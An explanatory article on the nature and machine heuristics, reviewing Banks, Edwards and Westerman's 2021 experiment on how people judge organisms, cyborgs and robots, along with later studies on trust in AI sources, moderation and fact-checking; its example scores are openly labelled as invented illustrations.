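# Nature and Machine Heuristics: Banks, Edwards and Westerman on How People Judge Organisms, Cyborgs and Robots

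## The two heuristics and where they come from

The nature heuristic and the machine heuristic are mental shortcuts by which people judge a thing according to the kind of thing it is. People using the nature heuristic assume that natural things are pure or innate, and therefore good. Those using the machine heuristic assume that machines are systematic and unbiased, so what they produce is good. In *The Space Between* (2021), Jaime Banks, Autumn Edwards and David Westerman asked which shortcut people use when they read about an organism, a robot or a cyborg (an agent with both organic and machine parts), and whether the kind of agent or the job it is doing triggers the shortcut. Chad Edwards, who founded the social robotics laboratory described in WMUK's *WMU Studies Our Relationship With Robots* with Autumn Edwards, was not an author of the paper.

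### Cue, shortcut, judgment

A heuristic is a learned shortcut that replaces a hard judgment with an easy one. Research on machines mostly draws on the account by S. Shyam Sundar, who studies media effects at Pennsylvania State University. In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) wanted to explain how young people decide what to believe online, where a story may have passed through a wire service, a newspaper's site, a newsgroup and a friend's email before it reaches them. Because nobody can check every link in such a chain, people look for a cue, meaning anything in or around the message that can trigger a rule they already hold, and they use that rule to judge the message. Banks (2024), in *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, summarizes this as "If stimulus, then heuristic, therefore bias."

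If a web page of advice on safer sex carries the name of the American Medical Association, the name acts as a cue. It brings to mind the rule that experts can be trusted, and the reader accepts the advice without weighing it. Sundar lists three conditions for this to happen. The reader must have the name in mind when judging the advice. The rule must come to mind easily, as frequently used rules do. The rule must also fit the question. Medical expertise is relevant to health advice but would add little to the credibility of a film review.

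Researchers use the middle condition, which psychologists call accessibility, to test whether a heuristic affects judgments. People seldom notice that they are using a shortcut, and asking them about it may trigger it. Experimenters therefore compare people who hold the rule strongly with people who hold it weakly, or bring the rule to mind beforehand with a prime, and check whether judgments differ.

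"Bias" in the formula means a leaning, which isn't necessarily an error. Sundar treats heuristics as generalizations that experience refines, and he points out that a reader can apply one deliberately while thinking hard. Trusting the American Medical Association about medicine, for example, is usually sound. The use of a heuristic is therefore weak evidence that a judgment was wrong.

### The machine heuristic

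The idea grew out of an experiment on news that Sundar and Clifford Nass published in 2001. Participants read identical online stories, but the researchers told them that either news editors, the computer, other users or the participants themselves had selected the stories. People rated the stories as higher in quality when they thought the computer, rather than editors, had chosen them. Sundar and Nass suggested that a computer's choice seems more random and so less slanted, and they called this the "computer heuristic". Sundar renamed it the machine heuristic in 2008, as Guzman (2020) recounts in *Ontological Boundaries Between Humans and Computers and the Implications for Human-Machine Communication*.

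Later summaries of that early work tend to omit two details. The favorite source was other users, so the computer outranked professional editors but not people in general. The heuristic was also an after-the-fact explanation, and Sundar wrote in 2008 that it was "probably" behind the ratings. A difference between two labels on a news story could reflect the shortcut or simply a dislike of editors.

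In 2008, Sundar also predicted that a machine-like interface would trigger the machine heuristic and that a human-like appearance would weaken it. Human-like features such as a voice or a personality may trigger a competing shortcut, the social presence heuristic, which rests on the sense of dealing with a social being. Which of the two raises credibility more should depend on the content. Machine-likeness helps where people want objectivity, as in picking news, and social presence helps with emotional matters. These predictions suggested that mixed appearances would lead people to conflicting judgments.

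A sharper test came eleven years later, when Sundar and Jinyoung Kim applied the heuristic to private information in *Machine Heuristic* (2019). They recruited 160 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and asked them to find and buy a plane ticket with the help of a human or machine chat agent. After returning the flight details, the agent asked for a credit card number, and participants reported how strongly they intended to give it. They also responded to five statements about interacting with machines, which measured how strongly they believed in the heuristic. According to Penn State's *People more likely to trust machines than humans with their private information*, the preference for the machine agent was much stronger among people who believed in the heuristic, and the kind of agent made no difference to those who didn't.

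The comparison with the human agent is the most useful because believers and non-believers were equally willing to give a human their card details, so believers were not simply careless with their cards. This is better evidence for a shortcut than the news experiment offered, but it is not conclusive, because Sundar and Kim measured the belief and did not instill it. Long experience of booking flights online could give people both a good opinion of machines and a greater willingness to give one their card number. Participants also only stated an intention to disclose their details, which is easier than disclosing them.

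The meaning of the machine heuristic had shifted. In the news experiment, it was the belief that machines are objective. In the ticket experiment, it was the belief that they are secure, because a machine does not gossip or try to take anyone's money. Sundar warned that the people who run the machine may well try to. Banks and colleagues went back to something close to the older sense, "systematic/unbiased". The name therefore covers several favorable beliefs about machines, and a person could hold one without the others, such as thinking a computer is impartial but not trusting it with a credit card.

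### The preference for the natural

Research on the nature heuristic has a separate history, mostly in the psychology of food and medicine. Most people in Western, developed countries prefer natural products and will pay more for food labeled "all natural". What they mean by the word turns out to be rather specific. Scott and Rozin (2020), in *Actually, natural is neutral*, describe an experiment that Paul Rozin published in 2006, which compared three versions of a tomato paste:

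- the untouched paste;
- the paste with sugar added;
- the paste with sugar added and then taken out again.

The last version has the same content as the untouched paste, yet people judged it the least natural of the three, below even the sweetened version. Two processes made the paste seem less natural than one did, even though the second undid the first. Most people judge naturalness by a thing's history, above all by whether humans have interfered with it, so removing the trace of the interference does not make it seem natural again.

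People infer other qualities from that history. Even when told that a natural and a synthetic vitamin are chemically identical, they believe the natural one is safer, and they prefer it. Some may doubt that the two are really identical, which would make their choice less strange. But surveys of students and of American adults show the same preference. Americans usually defend it on practical grounds such as health, yet the great majority of those who hold it keep it when told that the artificial version is just as healthy, and most keep it even when told that the two are chemically the same. The preference therefore rests partly on something other than expected benefit, perhaps on moral or aesthetic grounds.

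Expected benefit does matter, though. Scott, Rozin and Small, in *Consumers prefer "natural" more for preventatives than for curatives*, found that people want natural products more for preventing an ailment than for curing it. This is because people assume natural products are safe and mild, and they value safety more in prevention and strength more in a cure. When the researchers described the natural products as riskier and more potent, the pattern reversed. The preference for natural products therefore depends on the purpose, even when the product stays the same. This effect of purpose is half of what Banks and colleagues later asked about agents.

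Scott and Rozin think the shortcut misleads people. They argue that nature is the product of geology, atmosphere and biological evolution, none of which is directed at human welfare, so a natural origin is no reason to expect a thing to be good for anyone. They point out that plants make their own pesticides against fungi, insects and animals, and that these account for 99.99% by weight of the pesticides people eat and cause cancer at rates similar to commercial ones. Ephedra, a shrub from central Asia, was used in herbal weight-loss remedies in the 1990s and was linked to dozens of deaths in the United States before it was banned in 2003. Natural and herbal supplements still account for about 23,000 visits to American emergency rooms a year, and they are not subject to the rules for pharmaceuticals, partly because people assume that natural means safe.

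The "natural is better" shortcut has a respectable defense that doesn't assume nature is benevolent. Bodies and ecosystems have had a very long time to adjust to what has always surrounded them and almost none to adjust to a new compound. Staying near the old conditions is therefore prudent when nobody understands a system well and a mistake would do serious harm. On this view, the shortcut is a rule for situations people don't understand, which are common.

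This argument supports preferring the familiar, which overlaps only partly with the natural. A concentrated plant extract in a slimming pill is natural but new to the person swallowing it. Corn and chicken are familiar, but centuries of selective breeding have altered them thoroughly. Scott and Rozin add that fear of unforeseen effects applies to anything new and could have blocked antibiotics and water filtration. The argument also stops applying once somebody has done the tests. It can justify caution about an unstudied additive, but not a preference between two vitamins that a person accepts as identical, because that person sees no unknown risk in one that the other lacks.

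### Why the kind of thing matters

Both shortcuts start from a judgment about what kind of thing something is, which researchers call its ontological category. People make this judgment about each other so quickly that they don't notice it. The roboticist Kerstin Dautenhahn gave the example of a customer in a department store, who may wonder who the sales assistant is but knows the assistant is human and can assume a great deal on that basis. If the assistant is a robot, the customer first has to work out more basic things, such as whether it can talk or knows what blue is.

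Guzman analyzed 73 US adults' answers to the question "What is the difference between humans and computers?" The answers came from interviews for two projects, one on voice assistants such as Siri and one on software that writes news. More than half of the participants named at least two differences.

| Difference | Share naming it | How people drew the line |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 44% | Usually a matter of degree or type; people disagreed about which side has more |
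| Emotion | 44% | Humans feel and share emotion; computers do not, or only imitate it |
| Autonomy | 26% | Humans have free will; computers follow their programming |
| Origin | 18% | People make computers; humans come from biology or from God |
| Tool status | 14% | Computers exist for people to use |
| Flaws | 12% | Humans make more mistakes, waste effort and cut corners |

Guzman recruited in public places in one large Midwestern city, and her participants were highly educated, so the percentages give only a rough idea of how common each answer is. The participants' reasoning is more useful, and some of it seems to reflect the machine heuristic. Amy said that machines see "everything through the constant lens of logic and rationality", while people are erratic. Jaheim thought computters might be more honest than people because they do what they are told as well as they can. But participants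 disagreed about whether being a machine counts in a computer's favor. Devon, like Amy, thought emotion separates people from machines, but saw its absence as a flaw, since a computer in King Solomon's place would go ahead and split the baby. Curtis would consult a computer for some things, but on how to teach a lesson he wanted a teacher with twenty years of experience.

Origin deserves more attention than its 18% alone would warrant, because it also decided the tomato paste case. Autumn Edwards had already found that origin mattered when she studied how people grouped a human, a chimpanzee and a robot, in her chapter on animals, humans and machines in Guzman's edited volume *Human-Machine Communication* (2018). People saw the human and the animal as more alike because both have a biological or divine origin, whereas humans build robots. This grouping affected how people judged the treatment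 of robots, including the destruction of a hitchhiking robot called hitchBOT.

Cyborgs do not fit neatly into this sorting. *The Eternal Robot* (2020) gives reason to doubt that people place them on a scale from wholly human to wholly robot. Its participants considered a thought experiment in which a human and a robot exchanged body parts. For any given number of exchanged parts, the ratings of humanness and robotness did not add up to 100%, so something could stop being a robot in people's eyes without becoming human.

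The two heuristics therefore give no clear prediction for cyborgs. Researchers had studied the nature heuristic mainly by comparing natural products with synthetic ones, and the machine heuristic by comparing computers with people. Neither comparison includes an agent with cues for both heuristics. People might see a cyborg as pure as an animal and as impartial as a computer. They might just as easily see it as neither, if engineering makes it seem less natural, as adding a little sugar does to tomato paste, and living tissue makes it seem less like a machine. Researchers also didn't know whether people's judgments would depend only on the agent's category, or whether a technical job could trigger the machine heuristic for an organism and a natural job could trigger the nature heuristic for a robot.

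## The 2021 experiment on organisms, cyborgs and robots

Banks and colleagues tested both open questions, about cyborgs and about activities, in a single experiment. Participants considered a magazine article about an organism, a cyborg or a robot that was solving a widespread problem either naturally or technically. The three agents and two behaviors made six combinations, a 3 × 2 design. Participants then rated the agent and its solution for signs that they were judging by the nature heuristic or the machine heuristic.

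The paper's abstract omits the sample, the text of the articles, the rating items, the average scores and the effect sizes. It also gives no statistical definition of "dominant", the key word in the main finding. The bees and the scores below are therefore invented to show how this kind of design works.

### Six versions of a story

Suppose the problem is a shortage of pollinators on farms. The organism is a honeybee, the cyborg is a honeybee with an electronic implant, and the robot is a flying machine of about the same size. The natural behavior is foraging, which spreads pollen as a side effect. The technical behavior is following a calculated route and leaving a measured dose of pollen on each flower.

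| Agent | Forages (natural) | Measures doses (technical) |
|---|---|---|
| Bee | Agent and behavior both suit the nature heuristic | Agent suits the nature heuristic, behavior suits the machine heuristic |
| Bee with implant | Agent suits both heuristics, behavior suits the nature heuristic | Agent suits both heuristics, behavior suits the machine heuristic |
| Robot | Agent suits the machine heuristic, behavior suits the nature heuristic | Agent and behavior both suit the machine heuristic |

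The foraging bee and the dose-measuring robot are the least informative on their own. If readers call the foraging bee pure, they may be reacting to the bee or to the foraging. The mismatched versions help distinguish these explanations. A reader who calls the foraging robot pure is probably responding to its task, since nothing about its body is natural.

However, a mismatch between agent and behavior may skew readers' ratings because the story itself is strange. A bee that measures doses, for example, needs an explanation that a foraging bee doesn't. Any experiment that crosses agent with behavior has this problem, because familiar agents come with familiar behaviors.

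Asking readers how good the solution is also wouldn't be enough to tell which heuristic they used, because both lead to the judgment that it is good. A reader who admires the dose-measuring bee might see it as pure or innate, or as systematic and unbiased. The markers matter because they distinguish these two lines of reasoning.

### Agent, behavior or both

Suppose readers score how natural and pure the agent and its work seem, from 1 to 7. If the bee gets a 6 and the robot a 2 whatever they are doing, there is an effect of agent, meaning that the kind of agent triggers the nature heuristic regardless of the task. If foraging gets a 6 and dosing a 2 whoever is doing it, there is an effect of behavior, and a robot that forages can get the benefit of seeming natural.

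The effects of agent and behavior can also add up. A foraging bee might get a 6, a dosing bee and a foraging robot a 4 each, and a dosing robot a 2. In an interaction, the effect of behavior depends on the agent. Foraging might lift the bee from 3 to 6 but leave the robot at 2, as if people counted natural behavior only in something already alive and saw it as imitation in a machine. Researchers would run the same comparison on the machine markers, because one heuristic might depend on the agent and the other on the behavior.

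The cyborg needs both sets of markers at once. Say the bee scores 6 on the nature markers and 2 on the machine markers, and the robot scores the reverse. These made-up scores show what the cyborg's results could look like:

| Pattern for the cyborg | Nature markers | Machine markers |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 4 | 4 |
| Nature heuristic dominates | 6 | 2 |
| Machine heuristic dominates | 2 | 6 |
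| Both at full strength | 6 | 6 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

The two 4s in the averaging row could come from readers who all see the cyborg as something halfway. They could also be the averages of a split sample, in which half the readers see a bee and give it 6 for nature and 2 for machine, while the other half see a machine and give it 2 and 6. A researcher can distinguish the two cases only by looking at individual readers' scores, since in the split sample a high nature score goes with a low machine score.

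The cyborg also appears in two versions of the story, so people might rely mainly on one heuristic when it forages and on the other when it measures doses.

### The nature heuristic's uncertain lead

Banks and colleagues found that the nature heuristic may dominate the machine heuristic. They added that this may be due to "operational contexts", roughly the circumstances in which the agent works.

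"Dominant" could describe several different results. The cyborg might have scored like the organism, as in the second row of the table. The nature markers might have scored higher than the machine markers across all six versions, or they might have been the better predictor of what readers thought of the solution. A higher overall score would be the weakest evidence of the three, because it depends on how the items are worded. If people find it easier to agree that something is "pure" than that it is "unbiased", the nature markers will score higher for any agent. Researchers also had no common measure of the machine heuristic yet, since the validated seven-item scale in *Machine Heuristic: Concept Explication and Development of a Measurement Scale* dates from 2024.

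The caveat about context is serious because a heuristic has to fit the question, as Sundar argued with his example of medical expertise and film reviews. Purity seems relevant to pollinating crops, but it has little to do with sorting job applications, where most people would care a good deal about bias. If every article concerned the same problem, researchers could draw conclusions only about that sort of problem, even from a large advantage for the nature heuristic. The finding is best read as an advantage in one setting, and it doesn't show that people generally trust nature over machines.

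### The post hoc analysis

After seeing their main results, Banks and colleagues ran a post hoc analysis. It suggested that readers interpret an agent's behavior based on its category, and that this interpretation drives their judgment of the outcome. In the bee story, readers might attribute the same zigzag flight to instinct in the bee and to programming in the robot, and judge the pollination better or worse as a result. If this is right, the choice between agent and activity was too simple, because the activity matters but the agent determines what people take it to be.

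This is a claim about mediation, in which one variable affects another through a third. The usual analysis fits two equations, where X is the agent, M is how natural the behavior seems and Y is how good the outcome seems:

M = i₁ + aX + error

Y = i₂ + c′X + bM + error

Here a is how much the agent changes the interpretation, and b is how much the judgment of the outcome changes with the interpretation among readers of the same kind of article. The indirect effect is a × b, and c′ is the agent's remaining effect. If replacing the robot with a bee makes the behavior seem 2 points more natural, and each point is associated with half a point more approval, the indirect effect is 2 × 0.5, or 1 point.

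Experimenters who assign the articles at random can treat a as causal, because chance alone decides who reads about a bee. They can't treat b the same way, because readers form their own interpretations, and whatever led to those interpretations may also have shaped their approval. For example, some people give high marks to everything, which would produce a positive b, and with it an indirect effect of 1 point, even if interpreting the behavior had no influence on approval.

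The order could also be reversed. A reader might like the outcome first and then describe the behavior in flattering terms to match. Better statistics won't settle whether interpretation or approval comes first, because once the model allows the agent to affect both ratings directly, either order fits the correlations equally well.

The timing of the analysis is another reason for caution. Researchers who have already seen the data know which variables are correlated and can build a plausible chain from them. The chain may still be correct, but it needs to be tested on a new sample.

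A better test would vary the interpretation, the middle of the chain, directly instead of inferring its effect from correlations. Half the readers could learn that the bee's route was instinct and half that a trainer had taught it, with the flight and the pollination held constant. *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior* uses a similar idea. It opens with two robots that make a sandwich in exactly the same way. One runs on a very long list of instructions that fits only that table and that sandwich, and the other on a shorter list that could solve a range of problems. If people prefer one robot, the visible behavior can't be the reason, because it was identical.

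### Did readers use a shortcut?

If readers rate the robot as more systematic than the bee, they may have used the machine heuristic, or they may have stated a fact, since robots follow programs. The heuristic goes further by inferring, without much thought, that what is systematic is good. Researchers cannot tell from a rating alone how much thought went into it.

Bellur and Sundar (2014), in *How Can We Tell When a Heuristic Has Been Used*, addressed this weakness across communication research. Researchers often claimed that people were using a particular heuristic, based on clever experiments that never measured it directly. Bellur and Sundar called for studies that both manipulate the heuristic and measure it.

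Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2012), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, compare heuristics to stereotypes because both are learned knowledge that can vary in availability (whether a person has it at all) and accessibility (how easily it comes to mind). Showing people a picture of a robot manipulates the cue, whereas priming manipulates the heuristic by making it more accessible before any robot appears.

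In the procedure that Bellur and Sundar proposed, participants first receive the prime. The researchers then lead them to believe that an unrelated study is beginning, so that they don't connect the two and guess what the researchers expect. Participants next receive the cue and give their ratings. The analysis, called moderated mediation, tests whether the path from cue through heuristic to judgment changes with the prime. Bringing the heuristic to mind should strengthen that path if people are using it as a shortcut, but should make less difference if they are reporting a settled view of what robots are like.

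Bellur and Sundar illustrated the analysis with simulated data. In *Heuristics in digital communication media*, Ki Kim (2015) tried the procedure on 100 people. Kim primed some of them with a "being-here" heuristic and gave them smartphones with different screen sizes. Kim says the study validates the procedure, but 100 people is a small sample for a test that varies two things at once.

By this standard, the 2021 design is half complete. Banks and colleagues varied two cues, the agent and the behavior, and measured markers of both heuristics, but their abstract describes no attempt to make either heuristic more or less accessible. Comparing a nature prime, a machine prime and no prime would have increased the six versions to eighteen and required about three times as many participants to keep the groups the same size.

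A second difficulty is that asking about a heuristic can trigger it. Similarly, marketing researchers have found that asking people whether they intend to buy a product changes how often they buy it. A reader who never wondered whether a bee was "pure" can still rate its purity when a questionnaire asks, and the easiest way to do so is to rely on the category it belongs to. Reordering the questions doesn't solve the problem. If the questions about the heuristic come first, they can affect the judgment of the solution, and if they come last, the judgment can affect the answers.

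The questions can enlarge a difference in how readers judge the bee and the robot, even though everyone answers the same ones. They could not do this if they raised every score equally. But a question about purity brings the nature heuristic to mind for all readers, and the heuristic then helps the bee, which fits it, and not the robot. Without the questions, the difference might have been small or absent.

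### In defense of asking

Self-report is more defensible than these objections suggest, because the main alternative is to guess which heuristic people used. Xiao and Myers (2025), in *Following the Herd*, a study of online shoppers, point out that a cue may not trigger the heuristic the researcher intended. The length of a news article, for instance, can suggest that its argument is strong or that its subject is prominent. A robot in a magazine could likewise bring to mind impartiality, coldness or novelty. If readers approve of the robot's solution and nobody asks what the robot brought to mind, the researcher has no good reason to attribute their approval to the machine heuristic.

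Waddell (2025) gives a more exact defense in *The Effects of AI Attribution, Source Priming, and Story Topic Polarization*. Heuristics work below awareness, so people can't be expected to remember using one. Researchers can instead ask how much people agree with the rule in "if, then" form, on the theory that agreement rises while the rule is active. Waddell accepts that agreeing with a rule isn't the same as using it, but argues that this measure is more direct than having none.

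In his own experiment, he gave 820 Americans a news story under the byline of either a human reporter or an algorithm, and asked whether a story by an algorithm "must be objective" and "must be free of bias". The algorithm byline did not reliably raise agreement, so the machine heuristic did not explain how readers judged the story. Without those two items, a researcher could have continued to assume that it did. One weakness of the items is their absolute wording. Average agreement was only 2.89 out of 7, but people who reject "must" may well still rely on a weaker version of the rule.

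Response times can help test whether people use a mental shortcut without relying on what they say about themselves. In *How the expertise heuristic accelerates decision-making and credibility judgments in social media*, Meinert and Krämer (2022) reasoned that a shortcut should save effort and therefore time. Their 185 participants chose between sources and finished faster when a cue to expertise was present. But their choices also depended on other information, which a strict shortcut would have ignored. If people use shortcuts to judge the bees, they should rate the foraging bee quickly and the cyborg slowly, because the cyborg's parts call up competing rules. Slow ratings could also mean only that readers find cyborgs unfamiliar.

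### Reading about a robot

Written stories, or vignettes, give researchers more control than real agents do. A real robot and a real bee would differ in speed, noise and success, but a vignette can describe them pollinating the same field equally well. Any difference in the ratings must then come from how the story describes them.

Another advantage is that the reader is unlikely to miss what the agent is, because an article about a robot mentions it throughout. A byline is easy to skip. In Waddell's experiment, about 98% of readers correctly recalled whether a human or an algorithm had written the story when instructions had pointed out the author beforehand, but no more than 53% did without those instructions. Only the readers who got the instructions found the human's story more credible.

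But the wording of the descriptions can also affect judgments. "Instinct" and "program" each suggest how to interpret a behavior, so if a writer uses one for the bee and the other for the robot, the wording partly produces the result of the post hoc analysis. A magazine article also implies that somebody thought the solution worth reporting, which may raise every rating and leave less room for the agents to differ. And with only one story per condition, it is hard to separate the effect of robots from the effect of that story. Waddell guarded against this by using two subjects, the weather and the stock market.

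Readers of a vignette also have nothing at stake, since they don't have to eat the crop, stand near the machine or give it a card number. Their ratings are evidence of first impressions of a described agent, and a few minutes with a working one might change them. Banks has since used live robots, along with primes, in her work on moral judgment. Few laboratories could do the same with a cyborg. A reader who sees the word "cyborg" may picture an insect with a chip or a person with a mechanical arm, which are not obviously the same kind of thing.

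## Later tests of the machine heuristic

Since the 2021 experiment, many researchers have treated the machine heuristic as a trait, a belief that a person holds strongly or weakly before encountering any particular machine. Experiments should therefore test whether a label's effect depends on the strength of this belief, since a robot label might have no effect on the average reader but a considerable effect on readers who already think highly of machines.

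### Six kinds of label

Yang and Sundar developed their seven-item scale in three surveys, reported in *Machine Heuristic* (2024), which shares its main title with the ticket study. They wrote survey items based on their own definition of the heuristic and on 270 people's answers to open-ended questions. They then gave the items to 448 people and looked for groups of answers that tended to rise and fall together. In a third survey, of 411 people, they checked that the same groups appeared in a new sample.

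The surveys also identified six sets of labels that people attach to machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. Yang and Sundar treat these as formative indicators, which means that they contribute to the belief but don't have to occur together. Income and schooling both contribute to social class, for example, but some well-educated people are poor. Similarly, a person can think machines are fair without thinking they are expert.

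"Rigid" and "superfluous" are criticisms, and "complex" can be one. They don't fit the rule "machine, therefore good" well, because being systematic is close to being rigid. A program that applies one rule to every loan application protects people from a prejudiced clerk, but it also turns down the applicant whose unusual circumstances the rule ignores. People's assumptions about machines look more like a stereotype with good and bad parts, and the task affects which part matters. A reader in the 2021 experiment who marked the robot as systematic may or may not have meant it as praise.

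### Distrust of people

Molina and Sundar (2024), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI*, divided the heuristic into a positive one, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, and a negative one, the belief that machines can't make nuanced, subjective judgments. They studied which people would apply each one to content moderation, the job of finding harmful posts on social media.

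According to Penn State's *People who distrust fellow humans show greater trust in artificial intelligence*, the researchers told 676 Americans that they were helping to test a moderation system still in development. Participants read definitions of hate speech and suicidal ideation and saw one of four posts, which the system had either flagged or left alone. They learned that an AI, a human or both had made the decision, and then answered questions about themselves and their trust in AI.

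People who distrusted other people trusted the AI's moderation decisions more, apparently because they thought of machines as accurate, objective and free of ideology. Conservatives also trusted AI moderation more, and Molina and Sundar think this may be because they distrust the mainstream media and social media companies. "Power users", who have a lot of experience with information technology, trusted it less because they thought machines miss the nuances of language.

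The positive heuristic is a comparison of machines with people, so a person can agree with it because they think highly of machines or because they think poorly of people. Sundar and Nass's early news experiment had the same ambiguity. If the power users had learned from experience what moderation software gets wrong, their "negative heuristic" was closer to knowledge than to a shortcut.

Opposing beliefs can also cancel out in an average. *When AI moderates online content*, a companion paper that also reports on 676 people, found that users trusted AI moderation as much as human moderation, but that their trust depended on which heuristic the AI label triggered. A researcher who looked only at the averages would miss the two groups and conclude that the label had no effect, as could happen with a split sample of cyborg readers.

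In *When an AI Says It Is False*, Liao, Lee and colleagues (2026) told 291 American adults that either a human or an AI had flagged misinformation. The checker had weighed the evidence, had looked for telltale features of fake news, or gave no account of its method. Both the positive and negative machine heuristics predicted trust, and the negative one came up more often when the checker had weighed evidence. Participants also understood that method better than the search for features, so a clear explanation does not necessarily help an AI, and may remind people that the job calls for judgment. For Banks and colleagues' question, this suggests that the activity can affect which beliefs about machines come to mind.

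### The evanishing effect

Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026), in *Normalizing AI*, showed 233 people a tweet that made either an accurate or an inaccurate factual claim. The tweet appeared in the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Participants rated the source's credibility and the tweet's objectivity, bias and accuracy. The researchers also measured how strongly each person endorsed a version of the machine heuristic that concerns AI.

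People who endorsed the heuristic more strongly gave higher ratings for credibility, objectivity and accuracy, and saw less bias. In the full sample, ratings did not differ significantly between journalist and bot profiles. In a post hoc analysis, they differed only among people who endorsed the heuristic strongly.

If the heuristic is a belief about machines, its link to the ratings is odd. Such a belief should raise ratings of the bot but not of the journalist, just as it did not affect responses to the human agent in the ticket study. People who agree that AI is objective may give higher ratings in general, or may trust all kinds of news sources. They may also assume that journalists now work with AI, which would make the two profiles less different than the researchers intended.

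The post hoc result looks more like the ticket study's, but it is based on few people. If strong believers made up a third of the sample, only about 39 of them saw each profile. A significant difference in one group and none in another also doesn't establish that the label's effect differs between the groups. That requires a direct test of the interaction between belief and label.

Jung and colleagues' main result is that people recognize whether a source is human or AI, but this does not systematically change how they evaluate it. They call this the "evanishing effect" and think the heuristic is becoming less sensitive to the label. A single experiment can't establish a change over time, so somebody would have to repeat the same experiment over several years.

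The study could also have missed a smaller effect. With about 116 people per profile, a true difference of a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely ratings spread) would fail to reach significance about two-thirds of the time. The result is good evidence against a large effect of the label on short factual tweets, but weak evidence against a small one.

If the effect is real and general, it is a serious problem for any experiment that relies on agent labels. Researchers usually check that participants noticed the label, but under the evanishing effect participants would pass that check even though the label had no effect on their ratings. A null result would then be weak evidence about whether people hold the heuristic. Older findings might also fail to replicate because machines have become ordinary, even if the findings were correct when first reported. The 2021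 experiment is probably less exposed than most, because an organism and a robot differ in what they are made of, whereas a bot and a journalist can write the same tweet. Readers have also had much less time to get used to cyborgs than to chatbots.

### Fact-checks by a human and an AI

Source labels still mattered in an experiment on fact-checking. Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026), in *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, gave 480 people a correction attributed to a human, an AI, or the two working together. The corrections concerned either health or society and relied on either facts or logic. Both the AI and the joint source evoked a stronger machine heuristic than the human did. Yet participants rated the AI's fact-checking lower in quality and had more negative attitudes toward it, while they rated the joint source's work higher in quality.

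Zhang and colleagues also report that the machine heuristic mediated the AI label's effect on perceived quality. It may seem strange that the AI could gain on the heuristic and lose on quality, but the arithmetic of mediation allows it:

total effect = (a × b) + c′

As in the analysis of the 2021 experiment, a × b is the indirect effect, here through the heuristic, and c′ is the label's remaining effect. With invented numbers, suppose the label adds 1 point to the heuristic score and each point adds 0.3 to perceived quality. If the label also lowers perceived quality by 0.8 for other reasons, such as doubts about the AI's grasp of context, the total effect is 0.3 − 0.8, or −0.5. On this account, the heuristic raised the AI's perceived quality, but by less than the other reasons lowered it.

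The result would also be negative if b were below zero, so that people thought less of a fact-check the more machine-like they took the checker to be. They would then be applying the rule "machine, therefore worse", at least for this job. The unflattering labels in Yang and Sundar's scale make that possible, but only the account with a positive b fits the machine heuristic as Banks and colleagues defined it. That account also offers a simple explanation of the joint source's success, because a human partner removes the doubts and leaves the benefit of the machine.

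Social topics evoked a stronger machine heuristic than health topics, which Zhang and colleagues had not expected. Perhaps people most want an impartial judge where they suspect everyone of taking sides. The strength of the heuristic's role also depended on how much participants already favored algorithms, so in this experiment, too, the label affected people differently.

The joint source is a team of two agents, a human and an AI, so it does not test how people judge cyborgs. Readers can credit the AI with impartiality and the human with judgment, and can suppose that each catches the other's mistakes. A cyborg is a single agent whose living and machine parts produce one behavior, with nobody to check it. The human in a team also makes readers think of understanding or expertise rather than the purity in the nature heuristic. Still, the experiment shows that people can apply the machine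 heuristic to a source that is only partly a machine, and a cyborg might benefit from that.

### Lee's objection

Eun-Ju Lee, a media psychologist at Seoul National University, doubts that the machine heuristic works the way researchers usually assume. Her objection, set out in the interview *Minding the source* (Lee and Lin, 2025), starts from an older idea, "computers are social actors". This idea holds that people respond to computers as if they were human because they are not thinking about what they are dealing with. Lee says it was long a "Bible-like principle" in the field. Clifford Nass, who ran the early news experiment with Sundar, supervised her doctorate.

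Lee argues that heuristics have more influence when people put less effort into thinking. If the machine heuristic is one of them, people should treat humans and machines most differently when they are inattentive. But according to the older idea, inattentive people treat them the same. To resolve this, Lee proposes that people apply the machine heuristic only when they have the source in mind, which happens when something fails to match their expectations. In the November 2024 interview, she said the model still needed empirical testing and that she was prepared for it to fail.

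Lee's criticism seems to have drawn no published reply, though Sundar's original account offers a partial one. He allowed that people can use a heuristic deliberately while thinking hard, so the machine heuristic need not be strongest in people who are paying little attention. The two ideas may also describe different responses. A person can thank a chatbot out of habit and still judge it impartial when asked. But if people use the heuristic only after stopping to consider what they are dealing with, it saves them less effort than a shortcut should.

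Waddell's experiment on news bylines partly fits Lee's model, since the byline affected credibility only among readers whose instructions pointed out the author. The tweet results are harder to explain. Participants recognized the source, and an inaccurate claim from a bot should surprise anyone who expects machines to be accurate, yet the profile had no significant effect in the full sample. Lee could answer that few readers knew which claims were false. A better test would separately vary attention to the source and whether an expectation is violated, and measure the heuristic in each case.

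### Naturalness in judgments of AI and robots

These experiments test only the machine heuristic. None measured whether participants thought a source was pure or innate, and no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the nature heuristic against the machine heuristic for a cyborg or a part-living robot. A few recent studies included questions about naturalness, but for other reasons.

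Ruan, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Cutting or Trust Building*, told 160 people in China about a new white tea. In one version, AI-based equipment plucked, rolled, fermented and dried the leaves, and in the other skilled workers did it by hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the AI-made tea 5.91 for naturalness and the handmade tea 6.15, which was not a significant difference. They were less willing to buy the AI-made tea (5.49) than the handmade tea (5.87).

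The researchers included naturalness to rule it out as an explanation, but the results only partly do so. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about −0.04 to 0.52, so the AI-made tea may have seemed as much as half a point less natural, or no less natural at all. Their preferred explanation is suspicion of the company. In a second experiment, on wine, people who read about AI production were more likely to think that the firm was cutting costs at its customers' expense, and this statistically accounted for part of their reluctance to buy. In a third, on rice wine, the reluctance disappeared when the firm had a good reputation. People can therefore think well of a machine but still reject its product because they distrust the company that owns it.

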